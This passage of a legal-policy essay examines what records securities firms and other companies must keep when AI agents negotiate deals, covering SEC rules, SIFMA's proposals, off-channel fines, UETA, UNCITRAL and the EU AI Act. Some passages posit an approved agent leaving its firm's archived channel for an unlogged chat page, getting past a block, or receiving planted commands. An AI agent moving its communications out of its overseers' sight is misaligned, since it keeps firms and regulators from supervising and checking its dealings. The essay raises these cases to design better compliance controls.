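In October 2025 SIFMA, the leading trade association for US broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, asked the SEC to narrow both rules. Its letter, *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers, Investment Advisers* (2025), proposes that any "inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools" should not count as communications. The draft rules attached to the letter don't contain this exclusion. SIFMA explains in a footnote that the exclusion is unnecessary because the draft rules apply only to communications between natural persons (human beings).

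For broker-dealers, the draft covers messages between a person who must be registered with the firm, such as a trader, and natural persons who are current or prospective customers or who represent them. It also covers messages with other broker-dealers, and messages within the firm to more than one registered person. It covers all of these only if they relate "substantively" to the securities business. The adviser's draft keeps the four subjects, but limits outside messages to those with other registered advisers and with natural persons who are current or prospective clients or investors.

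The dealer's draft would not cover message 58, because an agent wrote it and another agent received it. Even if a human trader at the dealer had typed it, the draft would not cover it, because the recipient, the adviser's agent, is not a natural person.

Message 58 would fall outside the adviser's draft for another reason. The draft's list of outside parties omits broker-dealers, so the adviser could delete the message even if two people had written and read it. The omission could be a drafting slip, because the draft still lists trade confirmations among the messages to keep, and those normally come from broker-dealers.

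| Material from the bond trade | Dealer's duty today | Adviser's duty today | Under SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages 57 and 58 | Keep | Keep | None for either firm |
| An invitation to meet (message 12) | Keep | Probably none | None for either firm |
| An agent's summary for approval, and the answer | Probably keep, if its agent sent one | Doubtful, apart from details in the order memorandum | None, apart from the same details |
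| System prompt | Unsettled | Probably none | None for either firm |
| Reasoning trace and tool calls | Unsettled, with a weaker case for keeping them | Probably none | None for either firm |
| Final terms | Keep, as a written agreement | Keep, as a written agreement | No change |

Under the draft, both firms would still have to keep the final price and the right to adjust the quantity, but neither would have to keep the disputed words "in size". Unlike the current rule, the draft expressly covers written messages between the adviser's own people. If the portfolio manager emailed a colleague to complain about the negotiation with the dealer, the adviser would have to keep the email but not the negotiation itself.

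SIFMA says that firms could still keep more records than the rules required and that their duty to supervise employees would not change. Many firms would surely save their agents' messages to protect themselves. But each firm would choose whether to do so, and the firm that message 58 could hurt more would have less reason to save it.

SIFMA's reasons mostly concern people texting on phones. It argues that the original rules covered formal writing and deliberately left out speech, but that people then moved their quick conversations from phone calls to texts and the SEC read the rules more and more broadly. As a result, SIFMA says, firms now pay to store emojis and messages such as "I am running late" with no benefit to investors. It also objects that the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts in its cases over off-channel communications, which brought more than $2.2 billion in penalties.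 It wants a safe harbor under which a firm with reasonable policies would not violate the rule just because some messages were lost.

Much of this is sensible. When software transcribes a video call, a conversation that no rule covered becomes text, and firms need to know whether they must keep it. Making a dealer keep every request to shorten a research report would also serve little purpose. But an offer to sell $20 million of bonds is very different from a message about running late.

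SIFMA could fairly reply that traders have long agreed on bond prices by phone, that by its account the rules never covered those calls, and that a dealer shouldn't have to keep more records when an agent's negotiation replaces an unrecorded call. But a phone call leaves two witnesses, while the agents' negotiation may leave none. Keeping the agents' words should also cost little, since they already exist as text on both firms' systems. SIFMA's letter doesn't discuss agents that negotiate, and SIFMA may not have intended this result. An exclusion only for AI inputs and outputs that stay inside a firm would meet most of its concerns and leave message 58 covered.

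### The SEC's missing proposals

The SEC seems open to changing the rules. Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, said that the language of the adviser rule "still reflects a paper-based mindset" and that he wanted any update to be platform-independent (Regulatory and Compliance, *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda*, 2025). In February 2026 he pointed out that the SEC had not clarified which electronic communications the rule covers (MFDF, *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI and the Future of Investment*, 2026). In May, two trade groups for funds and advisers asked for a modernized rule in a joint letter (ICI, *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century*, 2026).

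In July the SEC put proposals on both rules on its agenda, both expected in October 2026. One would amend the adviser rule and the other would clarify "business as such", according to the law firm Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda Key Takeaways for Investment Advisers and Investment Companies* (2026). The SEC might even remove that phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). Sidley expects both proposals to narrow what firms must keep, because the SEC has labeled them "deregulatory".

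Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December, though the SEC did issue some others with the same October date. Its proposal on the custody of client assets was out by October 2 (Shaw, 2026, *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*), and one on trades between funds under the same manager came out at about the same time (Law360, *SEC Proposes Restoring Funds' Ability To Cross-Trade Bonds*). A proposal on executive pay followed only in November (Law360, *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*).

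A two-month delay doesn't mean the SEC has dropped the record proposals. The SEC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2026) states that precise dates are uncertain and that the list reflects only the chairman's priorities. Proskauer adds that most practitioners don't find the dates meaningful. The current wording applies to both firms until the SEC adopts a change, which normally takes a proposal, a public comment period and a final vote.

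A clearer definition of "business as such" would probably make no difference to message 58, because even SIFMA's draft counts buying and selling securities as a dealer's business. The dealer's rule would stop covering the message only if the SEC also adopted a limit to natural persons, so that is the wording to look for in the proposals.

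## What did the fines for off-channel messages teach?

The SEC spent more than three years fining financial firms under these two rules. Employees had discussed business in personal texts, WhatsApp messages and private email, which their firms did not capture or save. Regulators call these messages off-channel communications. These cases involved messages sent by people rather than agents, but they show what happens to a firm that can't produce a message like number 58.

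### From JPMorgan to the last settlements

Fines for missing texts used to be small. In 2020 the SEC fined JonesTrading, a broker-dealer, $100,000. Employees, including senior managers, had texted about business, and the firm could not produce messages that SEC staff had requested in an unrelated investigation.

On December 17, 2021, JPMorgan's broker-dealer agreed to pay $125 million for the same kind of failure, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). The CFTC (2021), which regulates futures and swaps, ordered the bank to pay another $75 million that day. The SEC said it had opened more investigations and gave other firms an email address for reporting themselves.

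The largest group of settlements followed in September 2022, when fifteen broker-dealers and an affiliated adviser agreed to pay the SEC $1.1 billion, as The Texas Lawbook reports. The CFTC fined eleven firms $710 million on the same day, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC, CFTC, and DOJ Crackdown on Unapproved Messaging Apps*. After the big banks, the SEC moved on to independent advisers, credit rating agencies and firms that advise cities on their bonds, as Morgan Lewis' *The SEC's Recent Off-Channel Communications Settlements Create More Uncertainty* (2024) describes. The last large group came in January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, when twelve firms agreed to pay a total of $63.1 million, according to A-Team Insight.

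In April 2026 the SEC, by then under new leadership, counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022, an average of about $24 million per action. Roughly half of the money came from JPMorgan and the September 2022 group. The SEC published the total to criticize the cases, calling them a "misallocation of Commission resources" that identified no direct harm to investors (reprinted by CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

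### How the SEC built a case

Many of these cases began with an investigation of something else. JPMorgan often did not search its employees' phones when responding to subpoenas and requests in numerous SEC investigations. Atom Investors, an adviser, discovered that its own records were incomplete while answering a subpoena about a third party. The SEC could show a violation without recovering every text, because a firm had broken the rule if its employees' phones contained messages about its business that were missing from its archive.

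Nearly all the firms admitted the facts, which Morgan Lewis describes as rare in SEC settlements. JPMorgan admitted that the practice was firm-wide, that managing directors took part, and that it had deprived SEC staff of evidence, sometimes permanently. It also accepted a charge of failing to supervise its employees. The SEC censured the bank, ordered it not to break the rules again and required it to hire a compliance consultant. Other firms had to keep a consultant for two years, report any discipline of employees and have their internal auditors review their policies. These terms appear in the Investment Adviser Association's *IAA Supports Modernizing Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), a joint letter to the SEC with the Investment Company Institute, which represents funds.

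According to a JD Supra summary, an SEC official said the factors behind the size of a penalty included the firm's size, the scope of the violations, earlier settlements, the firm's efforts to comply, and whether it had reported itself and cooperated. Morgan Lewis could find no formula in the resulting penalties.

### Did the fines punish anything that mattered?

Critics of the campaign usually point to Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco broker-dealer. The firm told its staff in 2008 not to use unapproved messaging and trained them on the rule every year. In 2017 it gave them a texting system that saved business messages, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a firm-issued device. It had censured and fined at least 17 people for breaking the rules. In March 2024 it told the SEC that several employees had still texted about business outside approved channels.

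The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) found a violation because the firm had not monitored its staff enough to ensure that its policies "were always being followed". The order calls the violation willful, which in this part of the law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that this monitoring standard "equates reasonableness with perfection" and left firms with no achievable way to comply (quoted at length in Radical Compliance's blog post *Another Take on Messaging Apps*). The Investment Adviser Association and ICI call the standard near-strict liability, meaning that a firm is liable for a lost message no matter how hard it tried to keep it.

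Qatalyst paid nothing because it had policed itself, come forward and fixed the problem. The SEC therefore considered a firm's efforts when setting the penalty, if not when finding guilt. But firms could not predict the result. Atom also reported itself, and it neither paid nor had to admit anything. Investment Executive reports that the SEC waived the penalty because Atom had come forward and promptly fixed the problem, but Morgan Lewis found little in the order to distinguish Atom from other firms that had reported themselves. PJT Partners reported itself too, yet it paid $600,000 four months after Qatalyst's settlement. This unpredictability seems to deserve more criticism than the liability itself.

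The other main objection is that nobody showed any harm. Uyeda called the penalties "astonishing" for that reason, according to Law360's *SEC's Uyeda Criticizes 'Astonishing' Texting Probe Fines*. At the CFTC, Pham (2024) went further in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Action*, writing that the agency had no evidence of a violation of its own rules and was piggybacking on an SEC investigation.

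The problem with this objection is that missing messages can hide the harm. No one can read a deleted text to find out whether a firm cheated a customer. An SEC official said that gaps in JPMorgan's records hindered several investigations into possible violations of other securities laws. Crowell & Moring's *Text Messages Lead to $4.47B Liability in Securities Fraud Case* (2024) points out that texts and similar messages often provide key evidence in fraud cases. This argument justifies a penalty, but it would support a fine of any size, since nobody can measure what was in the lost texts, and so it doesn't show that $125 million was the right amount.

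### SEC v. Arete Wealth Management

Almost every firm settled, so judges had little chance to examine the SEC's reading of the recordkeeping rule for broker-dealers. Arete Wealth Management, a Chicago broker-dealer, went to court instead.

In its January 2025 complaint, the SEC alleges that three Arete sales representatives sold investors more than $8.5 million of shares in Zona Energy, a sham oil and gas company, without Arete's approval. The investors lost nearly everything. Two of the representatives had arranged by text with the man who controlled Zona to raise money in exchange for discounted shares, and they told customers not to write to their work email. Arete's policies prohibited texting, but its chief executive exchanged business texts with staff on a personal phone. The phone kept deleting messages automatically until about May 2024, nearly four years after the SEC first asked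 Arete for documents.

Arete asked the court to dismiss the record charge, arguing that the phrase "business as such" in the dealer's rule was unconstitutionally vague. No court had interpreted the phrase, and the SEC had applied it to texts through settlements that bound only the parties to them. Arete also quoted SEC commissioners who had criticized the campaign.

In late February 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the charge. According to *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (Choe and Patrone, 2026), the judge had little difficulty with the phrase and could hardly imagine what it referred to except broker-dealer matters. The texts were about soliciting customers, investments, approvals and fundraising. The judge did not accept widespread misconduct as an excuse, and the commissioners' wish to modernize the rules did not help Arete, because the existing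 rules apply until they are changed.

The representatives also have to face the charge that they aided Arete's violation. They knew Arete banned texting, and they texted to avoid its review. The judge inferred from this that they knew Arete would not keep the messages. But the judge dismissed a separate theory that hiding their conduct off-channel was itself securities fraud.

The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, assuming that the SEC's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow it. The texts were also an easy case because they were plainly about selling investments. Message 58, an offer to sell bonds, would be just as easy on that point. But unlike Qatalyst, Arete had not tried hard to save its messages, so the judge did not have to decide whether a firm that had would still be liable.

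### After the campaign

Several firms asked the SEC to soften their settlement terms after firms that settled later got better ones. The SEC declined, saying the firms had "made a choice to accept the terms of their orders", as quoted in Financial Planning's *Judge orders SEC to release data behind $2B in WhatsApp fines*. Hill (2025), in *SEC Won't Modify More Biden-Era Off-Channel Settlements*, reported that the SEC turned down another batch of requests in June 2025.

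One of these firms, Apex Clearing, appealed, but the Fifth Circuit denied its petition on August 25, 2026, in *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). The judges accepted that Apex's settlement terms were stricter than later ones but did not think this made the SEC's refusal to modify them arbitrary, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Finds SEC's Denial Of Settlement Modification Not Arbitrary* (2026).

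The SEC brought no similar settlements between January 2025 and March 2026, when Choe and Patrone wrote. But when it amended its complaint against Arete in April 2025, it kept the recordkeeping charge, even though it was dropping other contested cases from the previous administration. FINRA has also continued to enforce its rules. In January 2026 it fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 for failing to supervise and preserve employees' texts, as Mondaq's *Dance Like No One Is Watching* reports. A firm that stopped saving messages because the SEC's chairman dislikes the old cases would be taking a considerable risk.

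The Investment Adviser Association and ICI support SIFMA's proposed safe harbor for firms with reasonable policies. Their joint letter cites a provision of the Investment Advisers Act as a model. Under that provision, an adviser has not failed to supervise an employee if it had procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect violations as far as practicable. The adviser must also have carried out its duties under those procedures and had no reason to think anyone was ignoring them.

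The model protects an adviser only from a charge of poor supervision, while the trade groups' proposed safe harbor would also excuse the missing record. The model also requires more than a good policy manual. Arete had a written ban on texting, and its representatives acknowledged the permitted channels in annual questionnaires, but its chief executive was texting the staff and so could hardly claim to have no reason to suspect a problem.

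### An agent has no personal phone

Much of the trouble with texting arose because employees used their own phones. Private and business messages were mixed together on them, so firms could not search them freely without invading employees' privacy. Customers also liked to text. Firms could ban business texting on personal phones and punish employees who did it, but they could not easily stop it.

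A firm chooses the systems its agent runs on and gives the agent its logins and network access. The adviser can therefore send all its agent's traffic through a gateway, a server that copies each message into the archive before passing it on. If the archive stops working, the gateway can stop the negotiation. FINRA already expects something like this for texting. In a 2017 notice quoted in JD Supra's *The Trouble With Texts*, it told firms that they must ensure they can retain the messages before they allow a texting app. Under a similar rule for the bond trade, neither agent would send message 1 until its firm had checked that the archive would receive it.

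The comparison still partly holds, because employees can use their own phones to work outside the firm's systems. Suppose the portfolio manager finds the approved agent slow and has an AI assistant on a personal account bargain with the dealer instead. As with off-channel texting, the firm has no record of the messages, but here they may be harder to recover. Qatalyst required employees to forward stray business messages to the firm, and they mostly did. A manager who gave the assistant one instruction and read one summary may not know that there are 96 messages to forward, or where the assistant's provider keeps them.

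An approved agent can also leave the archived channel without anyone intending it. The adviser's gateway might copy all A2A messages, but the agent might also have tools for sending email and filling in web forms. If the dealer's agent writes that its pricing desk answers faster through a chat page, the adviser's agent could switch to that page. The page is an unlogged endpoint, an address where the agent can exchange messages that the firm's archive never receives. The adviser's staff would not have broken a policy and would not think to report the exchange.

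Software failure may turn out to be the most common cause of missing records. An employee who texts off-channel keeps only their own messages out of the firm's records, but a bad update to the gateway could lose every agent's messages for weeks. The firm can also fix all its agents at once, which firms have not been able to do by training employees. The counterparty should have its own copy of each message, so the firm can often recover lost messages if it notices the loss before the counterparty deletes its copies.

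Qatalyst could censure and fine people, and the judge in Arete could infer what the representatives knew, but neither makes sense for an agent. The people who gave the agent an email tool or connected it to the gateway made the decisions that matter, so supervision has to reach them. They may be engineers with no training in securities rules.

### Strict liability or reasonable procedures?

The trade groups propose one standard for all missing messages, but agents produce gaps that firms can prevent to very different degrees.

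| Gap | Example from the bond trade | Adviser's position under strict liability | Adviser's position under a reasonable-procedures standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use an unapproved agent | The manager bargains through a personal assistant | Liable, even if it banned and blocked such tools | Not liable if it banned them, blocked them on its own systems and acted on warning signs |
| An approved agent reaches an unlogged endpoint | The agent follows the dealer's agent to a chat page | Liable for each missing message | Liable if it left the agent free to go there; probably not if the agent got past a tested block |
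| Capture fails | An update drops messages 50 to 70 | Liable, even if it recovers them from the dealer a week later | Not liable if it tested the update, watched for gaps and acted quickly |
| An employee turns capture off | An engineer disables the gateway to speed up trading | Liable, and the engineer may be too | Not liable if it limited and checked who could do this; the engineer may still be |

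The trade groups have the better argument about unapproved agents. The firm doesn't control the manager's phone any more than Qatalyst controlled its bankers' phones, and strict liability would push it toward increasingly intrusive searches of private devices. A firm has done about all it can if it offers an approved agent that people want to use, blocks other agents on its own network, and follows up when something looks wrong. An employee who deliberately bypasses those controls deserves most of the blame.

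That excuse is much weaker for an approved agent. The adviser decides which addresses its agent can contact, and it can start with none and add only those whose messages it records. If it gives the agent open access to the internet and a written policy against using it, the policy may look reasonable but do almost nothing. Strict liability would give the adviser a reason to block that access before the first trade. The regulator would also not have to argue over whether another firm's engineers would have thought of the chat page.

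An adviser should be responsible for its agent's off-channel messages even when it rents the agent from a software company. The adviser's clients did not choose that company, and the adviser can refuse to buy an agent whose traffic it can't capture. It is fair to object that agents are new and will find routes no careful engineer expected, and that a small adviser may not be able to inspect an agent it rents. But these objections bear more on the size of the penalty than on who should be responsible.

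Software failures call for something in between. A firm should have to keep its messages whatever causes the failure, but it should pay no fine if it finds the gap, restores the messages and reports any it can't recover. Qatalyst's settlement came close to this, but it included a censure and a public order. Morgan Lewis warned that self-reporting would almost certainly bring an investigation and a public order. A firm that expects a public order for twenty messages it has already recovered may decide not to report the failure. The SEC could avoid that by stating in advance that it won't bring a case over a minor failure that the firm promptly repairs.

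The existing supervision model fits deliberate shutdowns of the gateway well. The firm would have to show that few people could disable the gateway, that a second person had to approve any shutdown, and that an alarm alerted someone outside the trading desk. An engineer who disabled it anyway would be in much the same position as the representatives in Arete.

Where the SEC does allow a reasonable-procedures defense, it should ask for test results as well as policies. Qatalyst could not test whether its bankers would text a client, but the adviser can, at little cost, send a dummy offer through each of its agent's tools every night and check whether they all reach the archive.

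## What must organizations outside finance record?

The adviser and the dealer have to keep message 58 because they are regulated financial firms, which most organizations are not. Suppose instead that a carmaker's agent and a brake-parts supplier's agent bargain over 200,000 parts. In message 58 the supplier's agent writes that it "can do $98.40 in volume". The agents close the deal at that price with a right to adjust the quantity, and this time no employee reads or approves anything. When the carmaker cuts the order to 140,000 parts, the supplier asks for $98.65 each, and the difference over the whole order is again $35,000.

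Tax and accounting rules will generally require both companies to keep invoices and contracts, but neither US contract law nor the EU's AI Act would require them to keep message 58.

### A contract without a log

Most American law on deals between machines comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program used to start an action or answer a message without a person's review. Section 14 allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters had simpler software in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts within preset limits. But in their official comments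 they anticipated that AI might let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under section 9, a message is attributed to a person if it was the act of that person or their electronic agent. The supplier therefore can't disown message 58 by blaming its software. But if the supplier claimed that a hacker had sent the message, the carmaker would have to prove otherwise. The carmaker may use any kind of proof, but according to the comments, a security procedure, such as a code or a cryptographic key, may be the most convincing. The carmaker would have a weaker case if it had saved only the text of the message, without the login or signature.

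Under ordinary contract law, the meaning of "in volume" can depend on trade custom and the parties' earlier dealings. If the supplier's agent had used the same words in ten earlier deals, and the supplier had always filled smaller orders at the same price, the carmaker might win the case by producing those messages. But the Act would not have required either firm to keep them.

Section 12 lets an electronic copy satisfy another law's requirement to keep a record, if the copy is accurate and remains accessible. It does not create a recordkeeping duty of its own. The section exempts information whose sole purpose is to get a message delivered. That could cover some of the technical headers sent with an A2A message, but probably not the credentials, which also help show who sent it. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws advises keeping delivery information anyway, because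 nobody can know in advance what will matter.

Section 8 of the Act does give the recipient some protection. A sender that prevents the recipient from storing or printing a message can't enforce it against the recipient, and the parties can't waive this rule. If the supplier had put its minimum order on a web page that blocked copying, it could not hold the carmaker to that minimum. If the page allowed copying, the carmaker would still have to decide for itself whether to save it.

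Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract isn't invalid solely because electronic agents helped form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". If another law requires a written contract, a court may refuse to enforce an electronic one that the parties can't keep and accurately reproduce. Most US sales of goods for $500 or more need something in writing, so the carmaker and the supplier should have a file of the final terms that both can store, but they don't need the 96 messages that led to those terms.

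### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, reached similar results in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. A new Commonwealth model law on digital trade is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

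Under Article 5, a contract cannot be challenged solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act a message is, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the act is attributed to whoever uses the system to perform it. This rule suits rented agents better than the older laws do, because UNCITRAL assumed that the parties might have little control over how their systems work. If a carmaker rents its purchasing agent from a software company, a bid the agent makes is normally still the carmaker's, even if the carmaker did not expect it.

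Article 8, which is optional, can protect a party from some actions it did not expect its agent to take. Suppose the supplier's agent had misplaced a decimal point and offered the parts at $9.84. The carmaker could not rely on the offer if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the carmaker knew, or should have known, that the supplier didn't expect it. The supplier would want its agent's instructions as evidence. The carmaker might have a reasoning trace in which its own agent noted that the price was probably a mistake and accepted quickly.

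The carmaker should have known at $9.84 regardless of the trace, but at $88.40 the trace could decide the case if a court treated what the agent wrote as something the carmaker knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the state of mind behind an automated act but left the question to judges. Until they answer it, a firm has some reason both to keep traces that might help it and to delete them all.

UNCITRAL also considered requiring parties to disclose information about their systems, such as operation logs. It dropped the idea partly because it did not want separate contract rules for deals with and without human involvement. Instead, it wrote Article 9, which only preserves disclosure duties that other laws impose.

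It seems right that a contract doesn't need a complete log to be valid. If it did, the carmaker could escape a bad bargain by losing its own files. Under the existing rules, poor records mostly hurt the firm that has to prove something. But the rules give a firm no reason to keep messages that could only help the other side.

### The EU's logging duty

The AI Act requires logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses the system.

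Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, providers must build high-risk systems so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help providers and deployers monitor it in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control, for at least six months in most cases. Authorities can demand the provider's logs under Article 21. None of these articles gives the other side in a negotiation access to the logs.

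The Act is vague about what goes into the log. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum contents for only one group, systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. Providers of other systems must decide which events are relevant. Since the log's purpose is to monitor the system, a provider could plausibly record errors, software versions and human interventions but none of the words two agents exchanged.

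The words "under their control" could also cause trouble if a separate hosting company holds the logs, because the provider and the deployer might each deny controlling them. A deployer can avoid this problem by securing a right to the logs in its hosting contract.

An ordinary purchasing agent would rarely be high-risk under the Act, which has two main categories of high-risk AI. The first is AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an outside safety assessment. The agent that bought the brakes doesn't qualify, because it is not part of the car. The second is AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and border control. The list doesn't include buying parts from another company or the bond trade.

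A similar agent could be high-risk if it dealt with people's jobs or access to services. Annex III includes systems that evaluate job candidates or make decisions affecting the terms of someone's work, so an employer's agent that bargained over pay with an applicant's agent would probably qualify. A lender's agent that assessed an individual's creditworthiness before offering a loan would probably qualify too. An agent that only scheduled interviews might be exempt because its task is narrow and procedural, as long as it didn't profile the applicants.

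A company could make an AI system high-risk by accident. Suppose the carmaker bought a general purchasing agent and later set it to choose freelance designers and negotiate their fees. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The carmaker would then have to meet the provider's duties, including logging, for software it didn't write.

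None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to the National Law Review. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

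Governments have also begun to write guidance specifically for agents. Singapore published a model governance framework for agents in January 2026, and the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on agent standards the following month. Both are voluntary, so a company doesn't have to follow them unless a customer or an insurer requires it.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and argued that people should be able to trace every important action to a human principal, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all of this from start to finish.

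### What trading partners used to agree

Companies faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago with electronic data interchange (EDI), in which one firm's computer sends structured orders and invoices to another's. There was little law on electronic contracts, so trading partners wrote their own rules. The comments to the Uniform Act cite a 1990 Model Trading Partner Agreement as an example of how parties can agree on how to use electronic records, signatures and security procedures. Such an agreement could also state what each side would store and whose copy would prevail if the two differed.

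UNCITRAL still recommends this approach. Its guide gives an EDI agreement as an example of a framework contract for automated deals, and says such a contract may cover attribution, liability and the disclosure of information.

EDI was easier to record, though. An order had a box for the quantity and another for the price, and the computers rarely had anything to discuss. People had usually negotiated the main terms beforehand. Agents can bargain over those terms themselves, in ordinary language, so an agreement for them has to cover the bargaining too. In plain words, the carmaker and the supplier might agree to the following:

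- Only messages between the two addresses listed in this agreement can make or change a deal.
- Each firm answers for every message that its agent sends with the agreed login, even if another company built or runs the agent.
- Every message has a number, a time, the name of the firm, the person or desk responsible, and a label: offer, acceptance or discussion.
- An offer lists all its conditions, including any minimum quantity. A condition missing from the accepted offer is not part of the deal.
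- Before a deal takes effect, each agent sends back the final terms as it received them, and the two versions must match.
- If a price differs by more than 10 percent from the last deal for the same part, a person at each firm must confirm it.
- Each firm keeps all messages in their original wording for the agreed period. It also keeps its own agent's instructions, model version, tool results and approvals, but need not show them to the other firm unless the law requires it.
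- If the firms' copies differ, the version that both agents confirmed prevails. If one firm has lost its copy, the other's counts as correct unless there is evidence against it.
- Once either firm gives notice of a dispute, both stop deleting anything about that deal.
- Each firm gets the same promises on records from any company that runs its agent.

The clause on conditions would have decided the brake-parts dispute for the carmaker, since the final terms contained no minimum.

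Section 10 of the Uniform Act strengthens the clause on matching versions. If two parties agree on a procedure to catch transmission errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. The official comments give the example of an order for 100 widgets that becomes an order for 1,000 in transmission. Section 10 wouldn't help if the supplier's agent had chosen the wrong price and sent it correctly. The firms also need the 10 percent clause for that case, because it replaces the question of what each side should have expected with a number that software can check.

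The firms would probably argue most about whose record prevails. A carmaker with thousands of suppliers would want its own log to be the official one, which would be cheap to run but would leave each supplier dependent on a file the carmaker could alter or lose. A clause giving priority to the version both agents confirmed is fairer, and it puts a firm that deletes its copy early at a disadvantage. A court might not feel bound by such a clause, but would probably give it considerable weight between two businesses.

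### People who didn't sign

A private agreement gives little protection to people who aren't party to it. Suppose the brakes fail, and an injured driver wants to know whether the carmaker's agent accepted a weaker alloy in message 71 to get a lower price. The driver can't enforce the agreement's recordkeeping clauses, and the two firms may have agreed to delete everything after 60 days.

Competition authorities have a worse problem, because if several suppliers' agents coordinated their prices, the incriminated firms would hold the evidence and would readily agree on a short retention period. Only a legal duty to keep records would help. Contract law leaves room for one, since section 12 allows state agencies to set additional requirements for records within their jurisdiction, and UNCITRAL lets parties make their own rules only within the limits of mandatory law.

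Unequal bargaining power is a problem even between the parties. A small supplier will probably sign whatever the carmaker sends, including a clause that makes the carmaker's log the final record. A freelance designer whose agent negotiates with the carmaker's agent is in an even weaker position.

Many firms may have no agreement. UNCITRAL found that companies used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals under agreed frameworks, but expected AI to extend it to deals without such frameworks. A2A makes these deals easier because an agent can find a stranger's agent card and open a negotiation within seconds. If the two agents meet on a marketplace, the operator can impose record rules on everyone who trades there, and UNCITRAL notes that some algorithmic trading platforms already require disclosures. If they meet directly, the only records may be those each firm's engineers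 chose to save.

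## How much should be kept, and for how long?

In the bond trade, each firm could store anything from little more than the final terms to every word its agent read and wrote. The records it could keep fall into seven layers, which serve different purposes.

| Layer | Main purposes | What a firm loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Final terms | Disputes | Proof of what the agents agreed |
| Messages | Disputes, supervision, detecting misconduct | The words "in size", and any false deadline or planted command |
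| Approvals | Supervision, disputes about authority | What the portfolio manager knew when saying yes |
| Model version and settings | Detecting misconduct, reconstructing failures | A way to find other deals by the same faulty agent |
| Instructions | Supervision, detecting misconduct, reconstructing failures | The limit the agent had to respect, and when it changed |
| Tool results | Supervision, reconstructing failures | The day-old quotes behind a bad price |
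| Reasoning traces | Reconstructing failures, sometimes detecting misconduct | Clues to how the agent understood "in size" |

If both firms kept only the final terms, the adviser would probably win the dispute over the $35,000, because those terms include a right to adjust the quantity and set no minimum. The dealer needs the messages because its case depends on two words in message 58.

A record of an approval is of little use without the text the person saw. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the proposed action, its details, the sources that influenced it and some alternatives, such as approving it once or narrowing it. If the adviser stores that screen with the manager's approval, it can later check whether the screen included the words "in size". Many organizations can't even connect all their agents' actions to a person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026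 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software, in which only 28 percent of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

The model version takes up only a few bytes, but it is easy to record incorrectly. Model companies often offer a general name that points to the newest version, so a log with only that name won't show which version handled a trade in March. The adviser should save the exact version, the settings and the list of tools the agent could use. If the adviser later learns that one version misreads the dates on price quotes, it can find every trade that version made.

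System prompts change less often than negotiations happen, so a firm can store each version once and save only its identifier with each deal. The dealer's prompt, with its rule about $20 million blocks, serves much the same purpose as a compliance or supervisory manual, which makes the retention rule for manuals a precedent. According to the eCFR, the dealer must keep each version of these manuals until three years after it stops using that version. The manager's instruction belongs to a single trade and needs its own retention period.

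When an agent calls a tool, the firm needs to keep the tool's response as well as the request. A price service may let the adviser look up a bond's trading history years later, but that history won't show that the service returned the previous day's quotes at 10:40 one morning.

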